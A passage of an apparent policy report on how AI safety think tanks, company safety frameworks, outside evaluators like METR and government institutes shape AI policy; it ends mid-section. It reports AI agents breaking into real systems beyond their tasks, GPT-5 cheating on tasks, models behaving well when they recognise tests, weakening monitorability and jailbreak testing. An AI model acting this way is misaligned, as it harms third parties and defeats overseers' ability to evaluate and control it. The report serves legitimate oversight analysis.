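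With more than 10,000 submissions and such a long plan, some matches were inevitable. Suppose a centre makes 20 recommendations, and each has a one-in-four chance of appearing in the plan whether or not the centre suggests it. The centre can expect five matches, and the chance of none is about 0.3%. To show influence, it would need to match the plan much more often than other organisations that commented on the same subjects, or match it on details that only it had proposed. The White House has published the submissions, so researchers could make this comparison.

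An impact report should also include the recommendations the administration did not follow, because listing only the matches would exaggerate how much it listened. In 2025, three CSET analysts argued in *The Hill* against a federal moratorium on state AI regulation, saying that states were already building institutions the country needed. The administration's plan instead told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding, and to limit the funding if those rules might make it less effective.

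The think tank with the best-documented link to the plan is the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, rather than one of the safety centres. Dean Ball, who did much of the drafting at the White House, had been a researcher there and a prominent critic of SB 1047. He knew the safety centres' work well and may have used some of it, but he could choose the parts that suited an administration that wanted to speed up AI development.

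### Results of the four tests

The table lists the chip controls as three separate decisions because the evidence differs so much between them. "Influence" here means that the research or the people who produced it probably changed the decision, regardless of the policy's later effects.

| Decision | Timing | Content | Route | Counterfactual | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip equipment controls, 2022 | Fits | Close match | Strong | Probably later or narrower | Substantial |
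| Countrywide AI chip controls, 2022 | Fits | Conflicts with CSET's main advice | Strong | Uncertain | Moderate, mainly through former staff |
| Remote-access rule, 2026 | Fits | Partial match | None known | Probably similar | Weak evidence |
| Reporting duty in the 2023 order | Fits | Close match, shared by several centres | Strong for RAND | Some order likely, but perhaps without this threshold | Substantial but short-lived |
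| SB 1047 | Fits | Close match | Open sponsorship | Probably a different bill | Strong on the bill, but no law |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | Fits | Partial match | Indirect, clearest in California | Transparency laws possible anyway | Moderate |
| AI Action Plan, 2025 | Fits | Many matches, few distinctive | Mostly unknown | Probably similar | Weak evidence |

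## How companies use outside research and let outside evaluators in

The safety plans that California now requires large AI developers to publish began as a proposal from an outside evaluator. Companies adopted the idea about two years before any state did. They also use outside research in smaller ways, such as reporting scores on CAIS's benchmarks or borrowing RAND's security levels, but the safety plans have had the widest effect. Once companies had made public promises about dangerous models, someone outside the company had to check whether those promises were being kept.

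### From METR's proposal to state law

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, then called ARC Evals, set out the idea in September 2023 under the name "responsible scaling policy". People disagreed about how dangerous future models would be, but a company could still say in advance what protections it would need if a model turned out to have a certain capability. METR thought a good policy should cover five subjects:

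- **Limits.** Which test results would mean that it was unsafe to continue?
- **Protections.** Which safeguards does the company need at its current level of capability?
- **Evaluation.** How will it notice early warning signs?
- **Response.** Is it prepared to pause if capabilities outrun its safeguards?
- **Accountability.** How can outsiders check the policy, and what stops the company from quietly changing it?

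Anthropic and METR had been working on the idea at the same time, and Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's post. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the policy defined levels of capability and the protections each level required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place before reaching the next level. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments they would publish frameworks.

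GovAI describes these frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. METR therefore has a better claim than most think tanks to have shaped policy, although its idea reached legislators through the companies.

The state laws adopted the form of the framework more than its original content. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework and follow it, but the developer decides how strict it is. The developer may also loosen the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

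A company that can be fined for breaking its framework has a reason to promise less in it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups that sponsored SB 1047, has accused Anthropic of doing this. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports his complaint that the company wrote a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on models it uses only internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company needed the flexibility.

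### How the policies have changed

Companies have both loosened and tightened their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a separate category and reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. That September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks it tracks and extended its policy on models that might resist human control.

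Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 24 February, made the largest change by dropping the promise to pause alone. The policy now opens with recommendations for the whole industry, which are separate from what the company commits to do by itself. An appendix on competitors keeps a narrower promise to delay development if Anthropic is ahead of its rivals and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant. In return, the company took on new duties to publish a roadmap of its safety work and regular risk reports, with rules for outside review of the reports.

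Version 3.0 therefore commits the company to less action but more explanation. Whether that is a fair exchange depends on how good the explanations are and whether anyone can check them. Amodei defends the broader strategy as a "race to the top", in which a leading company shows that careful development is possible and others have to match it. The spread of frameworks in 2023 and 2024 fits that description, but OpenAI's clause about competitors and Anthropic's retreat from pausing unilaterally suggest that companies can also match each other in weakening their commitments.

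The policy also changes quickly. The first version lasted more than a year, but after version 3.0 Anthropic issued four more in under five months, the last on 8 July 2026. METR had proposed in 2023 that policies should not change quickly or without clarity. Frequent revision is sensible when the technology is moving fast, and some changes were probably small, but an outside reader who wants to check whether a company kept its commitments first has to find out which version was in force at the time.

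A framework also needs staff to carry it out. In August 2026, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The other groups may do the work just as well, but it is now harder for outsiders to see who is responsible.

### Grading companies from public evidence

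An outsider can also judge a company without its permission. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), the group behind the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, publishes an AI Safety Index that gives companies school-style grades. The December 2025 edition covered eight companies and used 35 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. FLI staff collected evidence on each indicator from public documents and sent the companies a survey. Eight outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded each company in each area, and FLI averaged the grades.

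Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind got a C. The other five (xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud) got a D or D−. No company got higher than a D for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of systems that may become more capable than people.

Critics usually complain that the index measures disclosure more than safety. Google DeepMind has said that FLI's assessment leaves out some of the company's safety work, and graders have less to reward when a company does not answer the survey. The complaint has some merit, since a developer that kept good safeguards secret would score badly, while one with well-written policies that nobody follows could score well. But secrecy is a weaker explanation for the low marks on existential safety, because a company with a convincing plan for controlling superhuman AI would have little reason to hide that it had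 one.

FLI's own position also matters when interpreting its grades, because it campaigns for much stricter limits on AI and chose both the indicators and the experts. The grades are best read as a measure of how far each company lets the public hold it to account. Assessing how safe a company's models are requires access to the inside of the company.

### How an outside evaluation works

An evaluation inside a company starts with an access agreement, in which the company and the evaluator settle what the evaluator may see, what it must keep secret and who decides what it can publish. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access", which is far more than most evaluators have had. The team's six members can use almost the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and have company hardware and office space, according to 春夏冬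 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

The company then chooses which version of the model to supply. In April 2025, for example, METR had about three weeks with an earlier version of OpenAI's o3 before the release. Results from an unfinished model may not hold for the final one. To measure what a model can do, an evaluator needs a version that does not refuse dangerous requests. Testing what customers could do with it requires the version sold to them, including its safeguards.

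Testing without safeguards can also be dangerous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

Evaluators also need information that testing the model cannot provide. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", a set of questions about matters METR could not observe itself. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. METR also had another AI system read GPT-5's written reasoning. This revealed many cases of cheating on tasks, but helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming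 on purpose. The evidence for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) included internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff.

Preparing material for an outside evaluator can uncover problems before the evaluator reads it. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for break-ins like the ones described above and found three. In August 2026, Anthropic staff who were assembling transcripts for METR found the fourth in a set that the search had missed. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

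The company reads the evaluator's draft before publication and may correct errors, ask for cuts or, under some agreements, block the report. The exchange can also change the company's own document. Early in 2026, METR reviewed one version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then a revised version three weeks later. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update its public report to match the revision.

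METR's donors pay for its work, whereas in a financial audit the audited company pays the auditor. This removes one obvious reason to be lenient, but relying on donations limits how many staff METR can hire, and it still needs the companies it evaluates to invite it back.

Most of these exercises have assessed one model at its release. METR now prefers to assess a whole company at regular intervals, as it first did in February and March 2026. METR (2026) considers this much more promising for risks from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. A company may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, and a test at release would come too late to cover that period.

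### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's review of 20 October 2026 illustrates what an outsider can and cannot establish. Anthropic's August risk report covered the models it had on 15 July, including some unreleased ones. In one section, Anthropic assessed how likely these models were to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions in high-stakes settings, such as work inside the company. It rated the risk as low, up from very low in February.

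A section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight claims. One is that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, so they could not do much serious harm unnoticed. Several others concern the models' inclinations: the misalignment Anthropic knows about should do little harm, and severe, undetected misalignment across a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". The rest deal mainly with safeguards meant to catch a model that misbehaves.

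Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called their review relatively lightweight and worked only from the internal version of the report. They could therefore see examples missing from the public version and judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion, but they could not look for evidence that Anthropic had not included.

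Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk had been low, but they thought this was mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The unpublished examples also made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence had suggested.

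The argument understandably relied mostly on the model's limited capabilities. Evidence about a model's inclinations comes largely from tests of its behaviour, and a model that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations and says that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The safeguards were not strong enough to make up for this weakness in the evidence. Anthropic claimed only that they were "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe if a model had severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed.

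An argument that a model poses little risk because its capabilities are limited goes out of date quickly, and it is not conclusive even when it is first made. Anthropic acknowledges that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it thinks, and that capabilities might jump suddenly as models grow. The review was published fourteen weeks after 15 July. If METR's time horizon for AI models was doubling every 3.6 months, it would have grown by about 85% in that time. The time horizon does not measure a model's ability to act covertly, but its growth suggests that low risk in July is weak evidence about the risk from the following winter's models.

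The headline "METR agreed with Anthropic" would therefore be true but rather misleading. The review also bears on FLI's index, whose critics usually worry that companies are safer than their public documents suggest. In this case the private evidence was worse than the public evidence, so grades based on public evidence can overrate a company as well as underrate it.

### More access and more redactions

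For its next assessment of Anthropic, the one of 5 November on automated AI research, METR had much better access.

| | Review of 20 October | Assessment of 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | The internal risk report | The private risk report and extensive other non-public data |
| Anthropic's power over publication | Could veto the review or cut any part of it | Could cut non-public information |
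| What Anthropic cut | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR's earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February report on the same subject, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. By November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had revised its threshold for automated research between the two reports. A company that sets a threshold, tests its own models against it and can change it is poorly placed to judge whether they have crossed it, so outside evaluators are useful for challenging its conclusions.

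Readers have to take much of the November assessment on trust, because Anthropic cut confidential information that it said could speed up other AI developers. That concern is reasonable, since a detailed account of how one company accelerates its research would help others do the same. METR did win the right to say that cuts had been made and whether its conclusions depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

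Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued six weeks earlier that this sort of gap does real damage. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that readers can form their own views. Other companies could then copy safety methods that work, scientists who do not profit from faster development could join the argument about standards, and everyone could see which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly. Cotra accepts that trade secrets make complete openness impossible, but thinks METR got fairly close in its August report on an incident at OpenAI.

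### The dismissals at OpenAI

After AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI asked METR to investigate. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. On 1 October 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed both of them, along with Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team.

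OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company later told *Fortune* it had found a pattern of misconduct, with several clear violations of its information policies. OpenAI gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or the incident. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the company called their conduct a "breach of trust". OpenAI also denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns or speaking out.

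The three researchers give different accounts. Korbak said that OpenAI told him, in person and not in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said that OpenAI's reason was her access to an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and the IT department had not removed it when she asked. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, which meant talking to outsiders.

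In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking to the press or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They wrote that Balesni had checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. They also wrote that OpenAI was still working out its internal policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak had tried to follow the policies in place at the time.

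The two sides' accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Talking to METR could have been Korbak's job, and he could still have told METR something that OpenAI had not cleared. Outsiders cannot tell without seeing the messages and the rules, and OpenAI has published neither. The researchers have an obvious interest in presenting their dismissals as an attack on safety work. Wang's case, as she describes it, had nothing to do with METR.

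Whoever is right, employees will tell evaluators less if they think they could lose their jobs over a badly judged message. An evaluator with a staff badge can search a company's files, but still needs employees to explain which ones matter and what they mean. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, and to honour Sam Altman's public commitment of 12 September to give evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Written rules would protect the company's secrets as well as its staff, so OpenAI would lose little by adopting them.

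### Three ways to make evaluation compulsory

Companies still choose whether to let evaluators in. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but a company can interpret such a pledge as it likes. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators with the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff for the task and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. The objection about authority is sound, because a bank cannot remove its supervisor, while METR's strongest sanction is to publish what it can and leave.

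Illinois will require large developers to undergo yearly outside audits from 2028. A year is a long time in this field, however, and auditors need a standard to audit against. They can check whether a developer followed its own framework, but a weak framework is easy to follow. Cotra thinks the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because companies' claims about loss of control are too vague to prove or disprove. On this view, evaluators should for now spend more time investigating and less time working through checklists.

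Under a second design, the government would license independent verification organisations, and developers would seek approval from one of them. The idea goes back at least to 2019, when Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a market of private regulators. The government would set the results it wanted, and the private regulators would compete to find the best ways of checking for them. To encourage developers to take part, California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, offered them a defence against some lawsuits if a licensed body had certified their model.

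Licensing lets a government remove an evaluator that passes everything. Governments need this power because developers who can choose their evaluator have a reason to choose a lenient one. Credit-rating agencies had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers of risky mortgage securities paid for their ratings and could choose which agency to use. A licensing office would therefore need enough technical staff to assess the evaluators itself instead of leaving that to the market.

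The draft bill that Anthropic showed to congressional offices would have used evaluators without requiring them to be licensed. This has some advantages while methods are immature, since licensing could fix today's tests in law or exclude a small group with a better idea. But it would have left developers freer to choose a friendly evaluator. A bad finding would also have had weak consequences, because the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz thought the draft had some good provisions but was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Depending on the final wording, a federal law of this kind might prevent the Illinois audits from starting.

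Combining the first two designs looks most promising. A law could require regular assessments, license the assessors and give them a right to the information they need. None of the three designs helps much if the company can still withhold evidence or decide what the regulator reads. At a minimum, the regulator should receive the unredacted report, even when the public cannot.

### Who would be allowed to evaluate

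Much also depends on who would qualify for a licence. In Washington, ethanelasky heard about conditions on profit status, former company staff and funding, but this account is second-hand, so the final wording could be quite different.

The for-profit condition is the hardest to defend. Besides METR, it would exclude SecureBio, a nonprofit that assesses biological risks and is also one of Anthropic's evaluators. It would admit Accenture, a consulting firm that also works with Anthropic as an evaluator and has a large commercial partnership with the company to sell services based on Claude. Supporters could say that businesses should be let in because a new industry needs investment and charities will never grow large enough to assess every developer, but that doesn't justify keeping charities out.

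The case for a waiting period for former company staff is stronger, since they may go easy on old colleagues or hope to return to a well-paid job. But working inside an AI company is one of the few ways to learn where problems are likely to be, and people with that experience are scarce. Beth Barnes, who founded METR and co-wrote its October review, used to work at OpenAI. Under American accounting law, an auditor who has worked on a company's accounts generally has to wait a year before taking a senior financial job there. A similar rule for AI could bar people from assessing their recent employer, or from joining a company they have just assessed, without stopping evaluators from hiring them.

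Funding restrictions would need the most careful drafting. A ban on direct payments from the company being assessed would not affect METR, but a broader ban on money from anyone with a financial interest in AI could exclude much of the nonprofit sector, because Moskovitz and Tallinn, two of the field's largest donors, both invested in Anthropic. If the law also barred companies from paying, only governments and a few donors with no financial interest in AI would be left to fund the work.

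Anthropic's test of independence is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR's team easily meets the first condition. Whether it meets the second is less clear when its members work in Anthropic's offices on the company's computers, though it is hard to see how they could examine its systems from anywhere else. A levy on all large developers, distributed to evaluators by a public body, would solve most of the financial problem. Companies would pay for the work without choosing who did it, and an evaluator could publish an unwelcome finding without risking its next contract.

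## How governments organise their own expert analysis of AI risk

A government can hire its own testers, as Britain and the United States have done since 2023, instead of licensing private evaluators. Governments have also sponsored international reports on what researchers know about AI risk. Ministers in countries without a testing team can rely on these reports.

A government institute has several advantages over a charity. Officials are better placed to ask for a model before its release, because a developer that refuses a government may provoke a law, while refusing METR loses it some goodwill. Staff with security clearances can compare a model's answers with classified knowledge of weapons and hacking, whereas CAIS limited its WMDP benchmark to background questions. A government can also pay for much larger teams.

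However, the institute has a single funder, which also controls it. CAIS carried on after losing its largest known donor, but a testing body inside a ministry could not survive losing its government funding. A new government, or the same one after a change of mind, can also rename the institute, change its subject or replace its director.

### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute describes itself as a directorate of the science ministry. Its budget appears to be roughly $80 million a year, nearly ten times what METR spent in 2024. That estimate is based on ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story that puts the American centre's $10 million at about an eighth of the British figure. The British institute has more than 30 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, according to its undated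 and probably old recruitment page.

Companies work with the institute under written agreements. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) lists government memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, and a research partnership with Google DeepMind that includes shared data and joint publications. By the end of 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 frontier models, run a persuasion study with over 76,000 participants and built a benchmark for early signs that a model could copy itself. Adam Beaumont, its director, says it also briefed national security agencies and ran exercises with them, which a charity would find hard to arrange.

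The AI Security Institute's staff test models partly by looking for a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Every system was still vulnerable to some form of attack. The rise is encouraging, but the time also depends on the testers' skill, so a more inventive attacker might need much less.

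The institute also found that two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had hacking abilities similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. A government that persuades closed developers to add safeguards therefore gains a few months before anyone can download a model with similar abilities.

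The AI Security Institute kept studying loss of control after it dropped "safety" from its name in 2025. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported on how easily developers can catch an AI agent that misbehaves. A common safeguard is to have a second AI model read the agent's actions and written reasoning, and block anything harmful. While testing frontier models before release, the institute tracked the conditions this safeguard depends on and found that many were weakening, some faster than it had expected. For example, models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read (AI Security Institute, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

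In August 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people. It had given the agents internet access so that they would have an attacker's usual tools, and in a few runs they went beyond their task. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened its controls on internet access, began to monitor tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume. Being part of the government was useful here too, because the National Cyber Security Centre had helped with the repairs.

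### The American centre and the unpublished framework

In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called the new body "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quoted him as saying it would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also focus on foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems.

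FedScoop thought the centre's main role looked much the same. It stayed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and was still industry's main point of contact for testing (NIST, 2025). But "demonstrable" is an important restriction, because nobody can demonstrate a loss of control over future AI systems in advance. An official who takes the word literally has little reason to study that risk.

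Within a year the administration wanted more testing, and in May 2026 the government signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change from its earlier approach. The centre was poorly equipped for the work. The administration had hired a director in April and fired them within days, and the next director resigned after a few months. The centre's annual funding of $10 million is less than the charity GovAI spent in 2025. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August Congress began to ask why.

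The centre has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 29 September President Trump ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence*. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House because coordination with the Commerce Department had been difficult. By November the White House had asked CAISSI officials to report to it informally, two former government officials told the Associated Press.

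Critics fear that the White House will soften or suppress findings that embarrass the AI industry. Others expect the move to bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen. As long as the centre publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has altered its conclusions.

A separate system for testing frontier models is equally hard to examine. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a presidential order of 2 June 2026, told officials to develop classified benchmarks of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access to those models for up to 30 days. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a law firm's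 summary, says this period comes before release to "trusted partners", selected organisations that get a model early. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, says it comes before public release, which would usually be later.

The White House's voluntary framework for testing AI models was due by 1 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Two days later a White House official said it was final but did not immediately explain which metrics the government would use or how it would report results, according to Rozen (2026), *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. The administration went through the framework with companies the next day and planned to give the details only to those taking part. That leaves researchers and allied governments to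 guess at the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Chris McGuire, who had worked on the 2022 chip controls, objected to "secret, voluntary rules". The framework was still unpublished in September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported.

Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, since developers could train their models on them and hackers could learn what the government looks for. But this doesn't justify hiding the procedure, because the White House could say who sees the results and what happens to a model that does badly without revealing any questions.

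Developers may also not feel free to decline a test, even though testing is voluntary. The order rules out a licensing requirement, but in the month Trump signed it, the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Forlini writes that this effectively took them off the market until the company had improved their security.

### How experts wrote the International AI Safety Report

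Governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit asked for a shared account of the evidence on advanced AI. The second full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed:

1. A team of over 30 writers, led by Yoshua Bengio, drafted the chapters.
2. Outside specialists read the early drafts.
3. Three groups then commented on a combined draft: a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and civil society.
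4. The writers considered the comments and used those they thought appropriate.

The nominating countries include China, India, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine. The United States, home of most leading developers, is not on the published list, though many Americans wrote or reviewed parts of the report. The writers held a wide range of views. They included Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, and Tom Davidson, whose methods the AI Futures Project has used to forecast rapid progress.

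Bengio and his co-writers had full discretion over the content, and the report makes no policy recommendations. They say this is because their aim is to set out evidence that policymakers can use. Probably just as important is that governments this different would not have endorsed a common set of rules. As a result, a minister can learn from the report that models increasingly recognise safety tests, but not whether to make companies test more.

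The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the obvious model for such a report. It also avoids recommendations, but gives governments much more control over the text.

| | Climate panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Writers | Scientists whom governments and observer organisations nominate and the panel's bureau selects | A team under an independent chair |
| Governments' part in review | Comment on drafts | Nominate experts who comment on a draft |
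| Final say over the summary | Governments, line by line | The chair and the writing team |
| Time between full editions | Usually five to eight years | About a year |

Line-by-line approval is slow, and it lets governments weaken sentences that threaten their interests. But a government that has agreed to every line of a summary finds it awkward to dispute the science later. The AI report avoids this process, so no government is committed to its findings.

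Speed matters more in AI, and even a yearly report proved too slow. In October 2025 its writers published the first of their short "Key Updates". Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had been new when the first edition came out in January and were now in everyday use. Over the same months, leading models had gone from solving about 10% to about 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics.

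The 2026 edition covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It leaves bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the first edition also covered, to other assessments, including one by a new United Nations scientific panel.

### The Singapore Consensus and China's institutions

A second international group has focused on what researchers should study next. Singapore's government held a two-day meeting in May 2026, and in July more than 100 contributors from 13 countries published the results. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) argue that rival companies and countries can share much of this research because they would lose little competitive advantage by doing so.

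The first version, in 2025, had three parts: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. The new one adds a fourth, societal resilience, because so many incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. This part includes patching critical infrastructure faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA. The contributors also prioritised the safety of open-weight models and tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent only the permissions it needs.

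Calling this a "consensus" slightly overstates the agreement. The contributors signed up as individuals, and agreeing that a problem deserves research is easier than agreeing on a limit. They admit that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents if developers had had stronger incentives to use them.

Chinese and Western specialists have rarely agreed on anything as detailed as the Singapore document. Five of its 14 steering committee members come from Chinese institutions: two from Tsinghua University and one each from the Shanghai AI Lab, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Concordia AI. Staff from Huawei, Alibaba and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) also contributed. China has spread this work across several bodies instead of building one large testing institute. In February 2025, some of them formed the China AI Safety and Development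 Association as a counterpart to other countries' institutes.

Their formal ties to the state differ. CAICT belongs to the industry ministry, the Shanghai AI Lab has government backing, and Tsinghua is a state university. Concordia AI, which calls itself a social enterprise, is the closest to a Western think tank. Outsiders know much less about how far officials control what they study or publish.

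A link to the state does not by itself discredit the work, since the UK institute is part of a ministry. But British journalists and members of parliament can publicly challenge that institute's conclusions, while Chinese researchers have much less freedom to criticise their government. The Chinese researchers' technical results on openly available models deserve more trust than their verdicts on Chinese policy, because researchers elsewhere can repeat the tests.

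### Where the staff, reviewers and tests come from

Official bodies depend heavily on the charities and think tanks. Former GovAI fellows work at the UK institute, and both the British and American institutes have used CAIS's HarmBench. The UK institute also ran a large test of AI agents with Gray Swan, the security company that Hendrycks co-founded, and found 62,000 vulnerabilities. For a May 2026 study of how oversight could weaken, it interviewed 25 experts, according to the AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*

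The institute also helps outside organisations by giving away Inspect, its software for running evaluations. Companies and academics now use it, and a small charity can use it instead of writing its own.

The international reports rely even more on outsiders. The 2026 safety report had writers from GovAI, Epoch AI, the Carnegie Endowment, Concordia AI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. RAND, GovAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reviewed it, and Dan Hendrycks and Helen Toner commented informally. Nine of the 14 people in the report's secretariat came from the UK institute. The Singapore document had contributions from Hendrycks, researchers from GovAI and IAPS, and the donor Jaan Tallinn.

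Few people know this subject well, so some overlap between the two documents' contributors is unavoidable. Bengio chaired the safety report and sat on the Singapore steering committee, and two of the three lead writers in Singapore, Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann, had also worked on the safety report. If a minister finds the same warning in both documents, it comes partly from the same people.

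## Criticisms of the centres' independence and the replies

When the same people write, review and fund much of the research on a subject, they may all miss the same mistake. Critics of AI safety and security research think this has happened, though they disagree about what the mistake is. Some say the centres exaggerate remote dangers, others say their work helps AI companies, and David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, has said both.

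### Who chose the questions

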